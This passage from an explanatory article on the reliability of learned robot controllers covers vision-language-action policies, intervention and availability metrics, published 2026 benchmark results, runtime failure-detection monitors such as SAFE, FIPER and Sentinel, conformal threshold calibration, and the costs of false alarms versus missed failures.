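# Reliability engineering for learned robots: restarts, early termination and safety monitors

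## Learned robot controllers and how their reliability is measured

Reliability engineering studies how often machines fail, how long it takes to get them working again, and how much useful work they do in between. Engineers developed its methods for equipment whose parts wear out or break in ways they could mostly list in advance. Neural networks trained on examples now control robots that fold shirts, pack boxes and pick stock from bins, and nobody can list in advance all the ways these robots will fail. The people who deploy them therefore add safeguards that run alongside the controller and stop, restart or correct the robot, or hand control to something else.

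The controller is a learned policy, trained from data to convert camera images, the robot's state (joint angles, gripper opening) and often an instruction into actions.

### A policy at work

*Habilis-β*, a technical report that Tommoro Robotics issued in February 2026, describes a packing job done by a two-armed humanoid robot. The robot picks one object with each hand from two supply bins that hold more than 100 jumbled objects, waits for an open box to come along a conveyor, drops both objects in as the box passes, and starts again. One camera on its head and one on each wrist supply the images.

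This robot's policy is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a model built on a pretrained vision-language network that already relates pictures to text. That network combines the camera images with the instruction. A second network, the "action expert", produces the motion from that result and the robot's state. The developers trained the action expert first on "play", recordings of people steering the robot by hand with no set task, and then on about ten hours of demonstrations of the target job.

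A VLA usually outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions, instead of a single motor command. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026), a Stanford dissertation, describes the standard scheme. The policy predicts the next h actions, the robot executes the first k of them (k is smaller than h), and the policy predicts again from a new image. For example, with h = 50, k = 25 and 50 commands a second, the policy plans one second ahead and replans every half second.

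*MANGO* (2026), a paper on automated testing of VLAs, reports that action chunks reduce the build-up of errors over long tasks, and the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) recommends them over single-step outputs. But if an object slips at the start of a chunk, the arm carries out the remaining actions as though the gripper still held it. Tommoro Robotics dealt with this by shortening its chunks and running the network more often, which was feasible because it had cut the action expert's computing passes from ten or more to two.

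### How small errors grow

A policy's errors can compound because its outputs help to determine its next inputs. Suppose the right gripper closes a centimetre off centre, so that the object hangs at an angle. The human demonstrators mostly gripped cleanly, so few training pictures look like this one, and the network's next output is less accurate than its last. The arm reaches the conveyor late, the object clips the rim of the box, and the picture now resembles nothing in the training data. By contrast, an image classifier that mislabels one photograph is no more likely to mislabel the next.

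Even without that feedback, small chances of failure add up over a task. If a packing cycle takes 30 chunks and each has an independent 0.5% chance of an unrecoverable mistake, about 86% of cycles succeed. With the feedback, one bad chunk makes the next more likely, so the chances are no longer independent.

*χ0* (Yu, Sima and colleagues, 2026) divides the problem into three parts for robots that flatten, fold and hang clothes. First, demonstrations cover only a small part of the situations from which success is possible. Second, the robot always acts on slightly old observations because there is a delay between computing an action and executing it. Third, ordinary demonstrations contain no recoveries, so a policy that gets knocked off course has no examples of getting back. To supply the missing recoveries, the researchers deliberately put the robot into failed states, such as a misaligned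 grasp or a half-dropped shirt, and recorded a person recovering from there.

More data of this kind helps, but Agia argues that no amount or variety will be enough, because everyday surroundings keep changing and a deployed robot will eventually meet a situation that leads to a mistake. Even very small changes can affect performance. PhAIL, a public leaderboard for policies on a physical robot arm, varied which side of the table held the destination tote and which held the external camera. The completion rate of Nvidia's GR00T N1.6 model fell by 22 percentage points when the two were on opposite sides, so that one tote blocked the camera's view of the other.

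### The safeguard loop

A safeguard runs as a loop beside the policy. It reads camera images, joint positions, contact forces and sometimes the policy's own action chunks, and turns them into a score for how badly the attempt is going or how close the robot is to a limit. When the score crosses a threshold, the safeguard raises an alarm. The alarm triggers an intervention, which may be a stop, a restart from a reset scene, a recovery move, a switch to another controller or a call for human help. Then the robot resumes work.

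Agia writes the middle of this loop as a function that takes the history of an attempt so far and returns either "ok" or "failure". Engineers can set its threshold from a small set of successful runs. The history matters because the policy itself may not use one. *Vision-Language-Action Models* advises developers to start with current images only, since long histories slow a policy down and can lead it to learn misleading cues. A policy built that way has no record that it has already missed the same grasp five times, but a monitor can keep one.

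The monitor is often still a person. *TCAM for Autonomous Deformable Manipulation* (2026) describes the robot that won one track of a 2026 manipulation contest. Its policy produced every movement without human help, but team members watched and stopped the robot to reset the workspace when a failed grasp, a badly misplaced item or a difficult wrinkle made recovery unlikely in the time left. They list automating that decision as future work.

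The conveyor job needs two kinds of protection. A task monitor estimates whether the current attempt will fail, and would raise an alarm if the gripper arrived over the box holding nothing. A safety monitor keeps the robot within limits that engineers set to prevent harm to people or equipment, and would stop the arm if someone reached into a bin.

### Reliability, safety and availability

Reliability is the probability that a machine does its job for a stated time under stated conditions. Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm. A robot that never moves is safe but does no work. If a robot fills 999 boxes out of 1,000 and breaks someone's wrist on the last one, it is reliable by most measures but unsafe. Stopping a robot usually makes it safer but reduces its output, provided that the robot has a safe state, which is a condition it can reach and hold without causing harm. Safety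 engineers also rate the safeguard by its probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it does not act correctly when needed.

The failure rate, λ, is the number of failures per hour of operation. If λ is constant, the mean time between failures (MTBF) is 1/λ, and the chance of running for a time t without failure is e^(−λt). An MTBF of 30 minutes therefore gives only a 37% chance of lasting 30 minutes and a 14% chance of lasting an hour. A constant rate is convenient to assume but probably unrealistic here, because bins get harder to pick from as they empty, and a robot that fails on an awkward pile once tends to fail on it again.

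Mean time between interventions (MTBI) is running time divided by the number of times the robot received outside help. A safeguard can change MTBI even if the policy fails as often as before. A robot that drops an object and picks it up again has failed without needing help, so a good safeguard can raise MTBI by helping the robot recover on its own. An oversensitive monitor can lower MTBI by summoning a technician when nothing has gone wrong.

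Availability is the share of time in which the robot is operating. With MTBI counting operating time only:

availability = MTBI / (MTBI + restoration time)

If a robot averages 30 minutes between interventions (its MTBI) and takes three minutes to restore, its availability is 30/33, or 91%. Halving the restoration time raises availability to 30/31.5, or 95%. Doubling the MTBI has the same effect (60/63), because availability depends only on the ratio of the two times. A team that cannot halve its policy's failure rate may therefore still be able to get the same gain by making resets twice as fast.

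The two improvements require the same total attention from the person on call but differ in how often they interrupt that person. With the faster reset, the robot needs someone about 1.9 times an hour, for a minute and a half each time. With the doubled MTBI, it needs someone about once an hour, for three minutes each time.

Availability also doesn't measure whether the robot achieves anything. A robot that gropes in an empty corner of a bin for ten minutes counts as operating the whole time. Ending such attempts sooner shortens the operating time between interventions, which lowers measured availability, but it can still increase the number of boxes packed. Availability should therefore be reported with a measure of output.

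### What a single-attempt success rate leaves out

Most research papers report a success rate rather than availability or MTBI. In each trial, someone arranges the scene, the policy tries the task once, and the experimenter records whether it finished within a time limit. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026), the paper behind the leaderboard, surveyed 13 papers with real-robot trials from 2023 to 2025. They typically ran 10 to 20 trials per condition, and none gave a confidence interval. *PhAIL* calculates that estimating one success rate to within five percentage points takes about 380 trials. A policy that succeeds in ten out of ten trials could have a true success rate as low as 74% (the lower 95% confidence bound).

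Another problem with a success rate is that it depends on the time limit. Arkhangelskiy proposes replacing the single rate with a curve, F(t), the probability that the policy has finished one operation by time t. If an operation fails beyond recovery, for example because an item is knocked out of the workspace, it counts as taking infinite time. The curve therefore levels off below 100%, and the gap is the share of such failures. A success rate is the curve's height at the time limit, so if two policies' curves cross, the time limit determines which one has the higher success rate.

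In his own trials, the ranking of the policies depended on the measure. GR00T N1.6 had the highest success rate at 30 seconds, with 51%, followed by π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, with 47% and ACT, a policy trained from scratch on the task's data, with 44%. π0.5 and GR00T were level on average time per item, with ACT behind. But ACT most often finished an item faster than a human operator steering the same arm, because its successes tend to come early.

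Yu and colleagues point to problems that a success rate does not measure, such as jerky motion, low throughput and repeated actions. Recovery demonstrations raised their policy's success rate, but in some trials the policy also repeated actions more often within an attempt.

For someone running a packing line, though, the worst omission is the drift that repeated work produces, because resetting the scene before every attempt removes it. In early experiments, Tommoro Robotics found that models trained on separate demonstrations could score well on single trials but deteriorate rapidly once the task repeated. It then recorded demonstrations as continuous streams, with each cycle starting where the last one ended, and changed the test.

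### The one-hour continuous run

In the *Habilis-β* protocol, the robot repeats its task for 3,600 seconds, and nobody rearranges the scene after a success. An intervention is either a timeout or an abort. A timeout occurs when the robot has not completed the cycle within the task's time limit, even if it is still working. A robot that picks up the wrong number of objects has until the limit to correct itself. An abort occurs when the operator ends the attempt, for instance with the emergency stop, because the robot cannot recover unaided. After either event, a person triggers a reset and the run continues. The bins start full. Staff shuffle the contents after five interventions in a row, and refill the bins if the level is below 10% and the robot has failed three times in a row.

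The table gives the results on the physical robot. The last column is 3,600 divided by the MTBI.

| Policy | Training data | Tasks per hour | MTBI (s) | Success rate | Interventions in the hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | standard | 19 | 46.1 | 19.6% | 78 |
| π0.5 | play and continuous | 79 | 94.6 | 67.5% | 38 |
| GR00T N1.5 | standard | 33 | 53.7 | 33.0% | 67 |
| GR00T N1.5 | play and continuous | 63 | 78.2 | 57.7% | 46 |
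| Habilis-β | play and continuous, sped up | 124 | 137.4 | 82.7% | 26 |

In the main comparison, Habilis-β completed 124 tasks an hour with an MTBI of 137.4 seconds, against 19 tasks and 46.1 seconds for π0.5. The figures come from Habilis-β's developer, which also trained the models it was compared with. The two models in this comparison were trained on different data. When π0.5 was trained on the same play and continuous recordings as Habilis-β, it reached 79 tasks an hour and 94.6 seconds, so the difference in data accounts for more than half of the gap on both measures.

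The test lasted only one hour per model, so the MTBI estimates are imprecise. If interventions occur independently and at a steady rate, Habilis-β's 26 interventions are compatible with a true MTBI of about 95 to 210 seconds, and the retrained π0.5's 38 interventions with about 70 to 135 seconds. On this task, Habilis-β is clearly ahead of the π0.5 with standard training, but its lead in MTBI over the retrained π0.5 could be due to chance because the two ranges overlap.

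The report calculates MTBI by dividing wall-clock time, including resets, by the number of interventions. This MTBI includes restoration time as well as operating time between interventions, so it cannot be used directly in the availability formula. Slower resets also perversely improve it. If each reset took ten seconds (an assumed figure), Habilis-β would have operated for 127 of every 137 seconds, an availability of 93%, and π0.5 with standard training for 36 of every 46, or 78%.

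A timeout rule also sets a floor on MTBI. A policy that never succeeds gets the time limit as its score, so a longer limit makes it look more reliable. In the report's simulated trials, the limit was 15 seconds for two tasks and 30 seconds for a third. GR00T N1.5 with standard training succeeded in 0.5% of attempts but still had an MTBI of 20.4 seconds, close to the 20-second average of the three limits.

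Speeding up a robot can reduce its mean time between interventions (MTBI), even if its success rate doesn't fall. Cutting slack motion out of the demonstrations raised Habilis-β's throughput in simulation from 250.5 to 572.6 tasks an hour. The success rate rose slightly, from 76.8% to 78.5%, but MTBI fell from 72.4 to 39.2 seconds, because a faster robot makes more attempts in an hour and so reaches its next failure sooner. An operator would accept that trade unless human attention were the scarce resource. The Habilis-β report recommends plotting tasks per hour against MTBI and never quoting either alone, which seems right.

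### Other measurements from 2026

In March 2026, PhAIL published results for four policies on bin-to-bin picking. The operator did not know which policy was running. The best policy, π0.5, moved 64 items an hour and went 4.0 minutes between failures or assists. A person steering the same arm moved 330 items an hour, and a person using bare hands moved 1,331.

The 4.0-minute figure warrants some caution because it comes from short timed episodes, typically eight items with a four-minute limit. SmolVLA, a small open model, completed only 10.8% of its items, against 48.5% for π0.5, yet still reached 2.7 minutes, probably because the timeout rule again puts a floor under the figure. Counting only safety stops gives a much longer interval. In Arkhangelskiy's later paper, operators stopped π0.5 in 4.2% of episodes, or about one in 24, which is more than an hour of running per stop if most episodes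 use their full time. Whether the robot needs a person every few minutes or less than once an hour therefore depends on whether a timeout counts as needing one.

Throughput figures also depend on what their denominators include. *WARP-RM* (2026), which tests shirt folding, counts the full four-minute limit for each failed trial but leaves out the time a person spends resetting between trials. *SuperSuit* (2026) includes timeouts, safety stops and resets, so the same robot would score lower under its rule. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulated factory benchmark, reports completion times alongside counts of failed, timed-out and unfinished jobs, because an average over completed jobs alone can favour a policy that finishes only the easy ones.

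Most reports of longer runs are developers' own claims. Yu and colleagues report running their clothes-handling robots for 24 hours non-stop, but calculating an MTBI also requires the number of interventions. Generalist reports that *GEN-1*, a model announced in April 2026, kitted car parts for more than an hour, folded 86 shirts in a row and packed over 1,800 blocks in a row, all without intervention. The company puts average success at 99% but says that some of the tasks it attempted fall below that.

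Generalist times a box fold at about 12 seconds, so a robot with a 99% success rate would fail about once every 20 minutes of folding. At that rate, any given try at folding 200 boxes in a row would have a 13% chance of success. A streak of 1,800 would be practically impossible, so block packing must be far more reliable than 99% or the robot must be correcting its own mistakes. The announcement includes no test protocol and no count of runs that ended sooner. Even an hour without interventions, chosen in advance, would only rule out a mean time between interventions (MTBI) below about 20 minutes at 95% confidence.

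The review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (July 2026) states that reliability over hours of operation "remains undemonstrated". This is fair if a demonstration means a run of many hours under rules fixed beforehand, with every intervention counted, but too harsh if a developer's recording of a good run is enough.

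## How a monitor detects a failing attempt and when it raises an alarm

The simplest task monitor is the timer behind a timeout. It catches every failure, but only when time runs out. Suppose the packing robot has 30 seconds to fill a box and drops an object after two. With only a timer, it carries on with an empty gripper for another 28 seconds. A counter can sometimes end the attempt sooner, for example after the gripper has closed on nothing five times, but an engineer has to think of each such rule beforehand.

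More elaborate monitors are designed to detect failures that nobody listed in advance. They are worth having only if they raise the alarm well before the timer would and stop few attempts that would have succeeded.

Elapsed time can also make a monitor look better than it is. In many simulated tests, an attempt ends as soon as it succeeds, while a failed one runs to the time limit. Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE*, a paper on failure detection for VLAs, point out that on one such test, the LIBERO benchmark, a detector that used only the number of seconds elapsed as its score would separate failures from successes perfectly. They removed this advantage by cutting every attempt at a task to the length of the shortest one before comparing scores. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, found the same effect in scores that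 add up over a whole attempt, which pick out failures mostly because failures last longer.

The detection rate is the percentage of failed attempts that trigger an alarm. The false-alarm rate is the percentage of attempts that trigger an alarm but would have succeeded, out of all attempts that would have succeeded. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the percentage of successes that trigger no alarm, so a monitor that raises an alarm on every attempt scores 50%.

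Many studies instead report the AUROC, the area under a curve that plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen failed attempt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. An AUROC of 50% means the score does no better than chance at telling failed attempts from successful ones, and 100% means some threshold separates the two groups completely. Because the AUROC summarizes all thresholds, an operator still has to choose one by other means.

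### Internal features of the policy

Each time a VLA plans an action chunk, the last layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, called features, which the network then converts into actions. To test whether these features already contain signs of failure, Gu and colleagues recorded them in simulation from π0-FAST, a VLA from Physical Intelligence. They found that features from failing attempts gathered in one region, whatever the task. In one attempt, the features entered this region only after the robot dropped a pot.

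Their detector, also called SAFE, works in four steps:

- **Input.** At each planning step it takes the VLA's last-layer features and condenses them into a single vector, for instance by averaging.
- **Score.** A small two-layer network turns the vector into a number between 0 and 1. The score is the sum of these numbers so far, so it can only rise during an attempt. A variant uses a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, and does not sum.
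- **Training.** The network learns from both successful and failed attempts, with one label for each attempt. Nobody has to mark the moment of failure. Training pushes the score up at every step of a failed attempt and down at every step of a successful one.
- **Alarm.** The detector alarms when the score crosses a threshold that varies with elapsed time and comes from successful attempts.

The extra computation takes less than a millisecond per planning step.

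For the physical test, the team ran π0-FAST on a Franka arm in 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer, putting a marker in a cup and unfolding a cloth. They collected 30 successes and 30 failures for each task, 780 attempts in all. They trained the detector on ten tasks, held out the other three, and repeated this with five random splits. The AUROC was 86.8% on new attempts at the training tasks but only 64.2% on the held-out tasks. This means that on held-out tasks, the detector gave a successful attempt a higher failure score than a failed one in more than a third of pairs.

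That is a poor result for a detector whose main claimed advantage is that it carries over to new tasks, although it still beat the alternatives. The best of them, which measures how close the features are to those of past failures and successes, scored 80.4% and 60.3%. In simulation, the same detector averaged 78.0% on held-out tasks. Gu and colleagues suspect that their real tasks were more varied, so the failures had less in common. Plots of the real robot's features did not show the clean separation seen in simulation.

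To judge how early the detector warns, a person watched recordings of the failed attempts and marked when they would have taken over. With its false-alarm level set at 15%, the detector often raised an alarm before that point in simulation. With π0-FAST on LIBERO, it flagged 40% of the failures after the first step. Nothing can have gone wrong by then, so the score must partly reflect how hard the scene or instruction is for this policy. An operator could use such a warning to avoid starting an attempt, but it doesn't show that the detector would respond to a dropped object. In the paper's illustrated real-robot failures, the alarm came after the policy had frozen or the object had slipped from the gripper.

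### Unfamiliar observations and scattered actions

SAFE needs recorded failures, and some failures cause damage. Several groups have therefore built monitors that learn only from successful attempts and flag departures from them. These monitors can raise false alarms, because a policy may still work well in an unfamiliar scene, such as one with a new tablecloth.

FAIL-Detect, by Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), compared many scores of this kind on policies trained for a single task. Gu and colleagues report that the best ones used a learned model of normal data to measure how unusual the current situation was. One of these, logpZO, trains a generative model on observations from successful attempts and scores how improbable each new observation is. Gu and colleagues adapted it to VLA features and also trained it on failures. On their real robot, it reached an AUROC of 64.4% on the training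 tasks and 52.2%, barely better than guessing, on the held-out tasks.

Römer and colleagues tried to distinguish harmless novelty from failure with FIPER, a monitor that raises an alarm only when the robot sees something unfamiliar and, at the same time, the policy's possible actions vary widely.

To compute the observation score, FIPER uses the policy's own image encoder to compress each camera image into a list of numbers, then feeds that list into two more networks. One has fixed random weights. The other learns to reproduce the first one's outputs on images from successful attempts. Their outputs differ more on unfamiliar images, so the distance between them measures how unfamiliar an image is. FIPER adds up this distance over a short window of recent steps.

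The action score uses the fact that these policies are random: the same image can lead to different action chunks. FIPER draws a batch of chunks from the current image. For each future moment in the chunk, it divides the space around the gripper into cells, counts the share p of samples in each cell, and computes the entropy:

entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

If every sample lands in one cell, the entropy is 0 bits. If half the samples pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, it is 1 bit, and if they scatter evenly over 16 cells, it is 4 bits. Variance, a simpler measure, would rate the left-right split as highly uncertain because the two paths are far apart, even though either would work. FIPER sums the entropies over the chunk, then sums those totals over a window of recent steps. It raises an alarm when both of its scores exceed their thresholds at the same step.

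Römer and colleagues used only successful attempts for training and calibration, with 50 for each of three simulated tasks and ten for each of two real ones. The policies were small single-task models, not VLAs. In one real task an arm folded a rope into a pretzel shape, and in the other a mobile robot pushed a chair under a table. Each real task had 20 test attempts, all with altered starting conditions.

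Balanced accuracy was 85% on the rope and 96% on the chair. On failed attempts, the alarm came on average 33% of the way to the time limit for the rope and 27% for the chair, or after about six of the chair's 22 planning steps. These figures are encouraging, but they come from very few attempts. Only about seven of the 20 chair attempts failed, and a single false alarm among the 13 successes would give a balanced accuracy of roughly 96%.

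Over all five tasks, FIPER detected 92% of failures but also raised an alarm on 35% of successes. Its balanced accuracy was 78%, against 69% for logpZO. All these results are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers picked each method's window length and threshold type by its performance in the same five environments. Requiring both signs clearly helped. With the same thresholds but only one sign required, the monitor detected every failure but raised an alarm on 95% of successes.

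### Disagreement between successive plans

A monitor can also compare consecutive action chunks where they overlap. If the policy plans 50 actions and executes 25 before planning again, as in the earlier example, each new chunk overlaps the previous one by 25 time steps. A large difference between the two plans for those steps suggests that the policy is switching back and forth between courses of action.

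In *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) built this check into a monitor named Sentinel. Because the policy is random, two single chunks can differ by chance or because the policy has settled on one of two good options. Sentinel therefore draws a batch of chunks at each planning step and measures the statistical distance between the old and new batches over the time steps they share. It adds up these distances over the attempt, so it can catch slight but persistent jitter that no single step would reveal.

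Gu and colleagues report that the original work used 256 chunks per step. This is feasible for a small policy but not for a large one. They found that drawing even ten chunks made π0-FAST take 2.2 times as long to plan, which is a serious problem because a slower policy acts on older images.

Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, kept the computation low enough for VLAs by comparing only the chunks that the robot generates anyway. They average the mismatch between the unexecuted end of the old chunk and the start of the new one, then divide it by the speed of the planned motion, because a one-centimetre mismatch matters more in a slow insertion than in a fast swing. They then smooth the result, because a single change of plan is normal.

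The monitor also uses a feature score, which measures how far the VLA's last-layer features lie from their average over the training data, scaled by how much the features usually vary in each direction. Either score alone can trigger an alarm. The monitor needs no examples of failure, but it needs the data used to finetune the policy and about an hour of preparation. It adds one to three milliseconds to planning times of 77 and 136 milliseconds.

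Each score detects some failures that the other misses. The mismatch score did well when the robot made fast, jerky movements. The feature score did better when the robot repeated the same action in a loop, which produces consistent but useless plans.

The physical tests covered six tasks and two VLAs, π0.5 and X-VLA, with roughly 80 attempts, apparently for each combination of task and policy. With thresholds set using 20 successful attempts to give 5% false alarms, the combined monitor detected between 33% of failures (π0.5 on a task involving a mixer) and 100% (X-VLA on a kitchen task). It raised false alarms on 0% to 33% of successful attempts.

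Warning times are hard to work out from Seligmann and colleagues' study because it reports an area that combines detection time with precision, the share of alarms that are correct. The area ranks monitors on the same task well enough, but its maximum depends on how often the policy fails, so it can't be read as a fraction of the attempt. For example, on a block task with X-VLA, Sentinel's consistency score gave no useful signal and never beat the timer, yet its area was 0.46 rather than 1.

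A score that works on one policy can fail on another. In simulation, Sentinel's consistency score was the best of six for X-VLA, with a nearly perfect area under the precision-recall curve, and the worst for π0.5, with 0.45. On Gu and colleagues' real robot, a single-chunk version of the score had an AUROC of 45% on the training tasks and 38% on the others, both worse than chance. It seems unwise to assume that a monitor validated on one policy will work on another, and this caution probably applies to a retrained version of the same policy too.

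### Predicted consequences and outside observers

The scores described so far are all computed from what the policy sees or plans. A monitor can also predict the result of the robot's actions and compare it with what happens. If the monitor predicts that the arm will move ten centimetres and it moves only two, something is probably blocking the arm.

Seligmann and colleagues tested one such method, RAPT, which was designed for walking humanoids. It uses a recurrent network to predict the robot's own position readings from past readings and actions. On four of the real tasks it did somewhat worse than VLA-FAIL, with an average area under the precision-recall curve of 0.85 against 0.94 on X-VLA and 0.71 against 0.77 on π0.5. RAPT received only the positions of the arm and gripper, so it could not detect that a box had moved. Predicting future camera images could reveal such changes, but Seligmann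 and colleagues consider it computationally demanding and noisy. Römer and colleagues describe another approach, which trains a failure detector on the internal representation of a visual world model, a network that learns how scenes change, but this again requires examples of failures.

None of these methods is well suited to detecting a robot that smoothly does the wrong thing. If the packing robot neatly places one object in the box instead of two, the scene may look familiar and successive plans may agree. Detecting this failure requires checking the robot's behavior against the task. In Sentinel, a vision-language model outside the policy does this. It receives the video so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit, and answers either "ok" or "failure". Without the times, a slow robot that is making progress can look like a stuck one.

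Agia and colleagues used GPT-4o, which took 14.0 seconds on average to reply. A policy that replans every half second would produce 28 more chunks in that time. They therefore used the consistency score to detect urgent failures and GPT-4o only to detect failures of progress, where a delay of a few seconds matters less. The 14-second figure dates from 2024, and a current model may well be faster.

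Sentinel stops the robot if either part raises an alarm. Its developers report that it caught over 97% of failures by diffusion policies (a common type of small generative policy) across simulated and real tasks, and 18% more than either part alone. The real tasks included the chair-pushing job, from which Römer and colleagues later took 30 attempts for their own tests. Seligmann and colleagues suggest adding an observer of this kind to their monitor, VLA-FAIL, because it can miss a robot that stops or ignores its instruction.

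### Setting the threshold

Whatever the score, someone has to decide how high it may go before the monitor alarms. Most of these studies use conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets the threshold from a batch of successful attempts. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

1. Run the policy until there are n successful attempts, and record the highest score that each one reached.
2. Choose an acceptable false-alarm rate, α.
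3. Sort the n highest scores from lowest to highest, and set the threshold at the one with rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.

With 39 attempts and α = 5%, the rank is 40 × 0.95 = 38, so the threshold is the 38th of the 39 scores.

This works because, if a new successful attempt and the original 39 all arose under the same conditions, the new one is equally likely to have any rank among the 40. It crosses the threshold only if it ranks 39th or 40th, which has a probability of 2/40, or 5%. This holds regardless of how the scores are distributed or whether successive steps within an attempt are related.

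The formula requires at least 19 successes for α = 5%. With only ten, it gives a rank of 11, which exceeds the number of successes, and the lowest false-alarm rate the method can guarantee is 1/11, or 9.1%. Römer and colleagues had ten calibration attempts for each real task and averaged their results over ten levels of α from 1% to 10%. Under this rule, only the 10% level has a finite threshold.

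With 20 attempts and α = 5%, the rank is 20, so the threshold is the highest of the 20 scores. A single unusual success can then set the threshold so high that the monitor misses almost every failure. Seligmann and colleagues calibrated on 20 successes, and their feature score caught only 3% of π0.5's failures on the block task and 1% on the kitchen task. They attribute such results to outliers in the calibration attempts.

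The 5% is also an average over many possible calibrations. A set of 39 attempts may contain unusually low scores and give a threshold that is too strict. For about 9% of sets of this size, the true false-alarm rate will be above 10%. An operator who calibrates once and then runs the robot for months keeps using the threshold from that one set.

A monitor that raises an alarm only when two scores both cross their thresholds, as FIPER does, cannot raise more false alarms than either score would alone, so the 5% bound still holds. If either score can trigger the alarm, as in VLA-FAIL, the false alarm rate can reach 10%. Keeping it to 5% would mean calibrating each score at 2.5%, which takes at least 39 successes.

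The method does not guarantee any rate of detecting failures, because the calibration attempts all succeeded and so contain no information about failures. Replacing the score with random numbers and following the same three steps would still produce a monitor that stays within its false-alarm limit, but it would catch only about 5% of failures. The detection rate has to be measured on failed attempts, and most of these studies had far too few for a credible estimate.

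### False alarms per step and per attempt

A false-alarm rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether it applies to a step or to a whole attempt. If a monitor checks the robot 100 times during an attempt, and each check independently has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Keeping that chance to 5% per attempt would require a rate of about 0.05% per step. Real scores change gradually, so false alarms tend to cluster and affect fewer than 63% of attempts, but the rate per attempt can still be many times the rate per step. Calibrating on each attempt's highest score avoids the problem because the resulting rate applies to whole attempts.

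FIPER's headline results do not have this protection, because Römer and colleagues computed a separate threshold for each time step and state that their proof does not cover such thresholds. They also tested two types that the proof does cover, a constant threshold based on each attempt's highest score and a band that changes over time but still treats the attempt as a whole. The table gives the averages over all five tasks.

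| Threshold | Failures detected | False alarms | Time of alarm (share of limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate for each step | 92% | 35% | 30% |
| Constant | 59% | 13% | 45% |
| Band over the whole attempt | 72% | 16% | 47% |

Much of FIPER's speed and sensitivity therefore came from giving up the guarantee. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm false alarms do compared with missed failures. Balanced accuracy doesn't help with this choice, because it is 78% in both the first and last rows.

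A monitor can have a good detection score and still raise too many false alarms to be useful. Mahato and Ren's probe (June 2026), a small classifier that reads a model's internal features, had an AUROC of 0.972 but raised 3.32 warnings per clean attempt. AUROC measures how well scores rank, not how often they cross a particular threshold. A technician who answered every warning would be called out more than three times during an attempt that needed no help. The RESCUE study found that good detection scores do not necessarily lower the cost of running a robot either.

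A monitor can avoid some false alarms by requiring evidence of failure to persist over several steps. When Römer and colleagues judged each step on its own, as originally proposed for logpZO, they got false alarms on most successful attempts. Adding up the score over the last few steps reduced these considerably and delayed the alarm only slightly.

### When conditions change after calibration

The conformal bound holds only if new attempts resemble the calibration attempts. Gu and colleagues set their thresholds on the training tasks and applied them to held-out tasks. The false alarm rate exceeded the chosen level on three of their five benchmarks, including the real robot. Römer and colleagues probably had a similar problem. The levels they chose averaged 5.5%, but the two types of threshold backed by a proof gave false alarm rates of 13% and 16%. Most of their test attempts involved altered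 objects or starting positions, while their calibration attempts did not.

On a packing line, the stock changes, the gripper pads wear, the afternoon sun reaches the conveyor, and the developer releases a new version of the policy. Any of these can shift the monitor's scores for successful attempts. A policy update causes particular problems for monitors that use the policy's internal features, because it changes those features.

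The obvious response is to recalibrate, which is quick for a fast, repetitive job. Tommoro Robotics reported 124 completed tasks an hour for Habilis-β, and at that rate collecting 39 successes takes about 19 minutes. At the 19 an hour of π0.5 with standard training, it takes about two hours. Someone also has to confirm that the attempts succeeded. This method doesn't work for a robot that rarely does the same task twice, because no batch of past successes resembles the next attempt.

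VLA-TuG, a 2026 method, addresses this harder case. Its error bounds held on unseen tasks in up to 86% of runs, against at most 21% for the methods compared with it. Even in the best case, the bound failed in about one run in seven. An operator can tolerate this if a broken bound means some extra restarts, but it is more serious if the monitor is supposed to keep the arm away from someone's hand. Seligmann and colleagues warn against relying on VLA-FAIL's predictions alone for safety when robots work around people.

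## Stopping too early versus carrying on too long

Lowering a monitor's threshold catches more failures but also interrupts more successful attempts. The detector in *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026), a recovery method for VLAs, flagged 80% of failing attempts and 2.0% of successful ones at one threshold, and 96% and 6.1% at a lower one. Only 135 of the 2,772 test attempts failed, so the lower threshold would catch about 22 more failures and interrupt about 108 more successes. Whether five extra interruptions are acceptable for each extra failure caught depends on the consequences of each, which detection rates don't measure.

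### Pricing the four outcomes

An attempt left alone will either succeed or fail, and in either case the monitor may or may not raise an alarm. Suppose the packing robot stops and restarts on every alarm. If there is no alarm, the attempt runs as it would without a monitor. A good attempt fills its box. A bad one, called a continued failure, runs to the time limit, and then someone resets the scene.

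An alarm on a failing attempt saves the operator only the time between the alarm and the time limit, because the scene needed a reset anyway. An alarm on a good attempt is a premature termination. It forces an unnecessary reset, and the robot has to do the whole job again, with the usual risk of failing. It saves only the time that the interrupted attempt would have taken to finish.

In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) assign costs to these outcomes for simulated robots, using the cost of one reset as the unit. They assume that a typical successful attempt costs a tenth as much as a reset. The table shows the costs for one policy, OpenVLA-OFT (a VLA), with a simple monitor that counts the planning steps since the gripper last moved more than a centimetre.

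| | No alarm | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt would have succeeded | no change | costs 1.24 resets |
| Attempt would have failed | no change | saves 0.09 resets |

One false alarm therefore wipes out the savings from about 14 correct ones.

### The break-even false-alarm rate

From these prices, the researchers derive the highest false-alarm rate at which the monitor still pays for itself. The calculation uses the following quantities:

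- p is the share of attempts that fail when nobody intervenes.
- d is the share of those failing attempts on which the monitor alarms.
- f is the false-alarm rate.
- c is the cost of running the robot for one time step.
- Tf is the step at which a failing attempt would end by itself, and td is the average step of the alarm on failing attempts.
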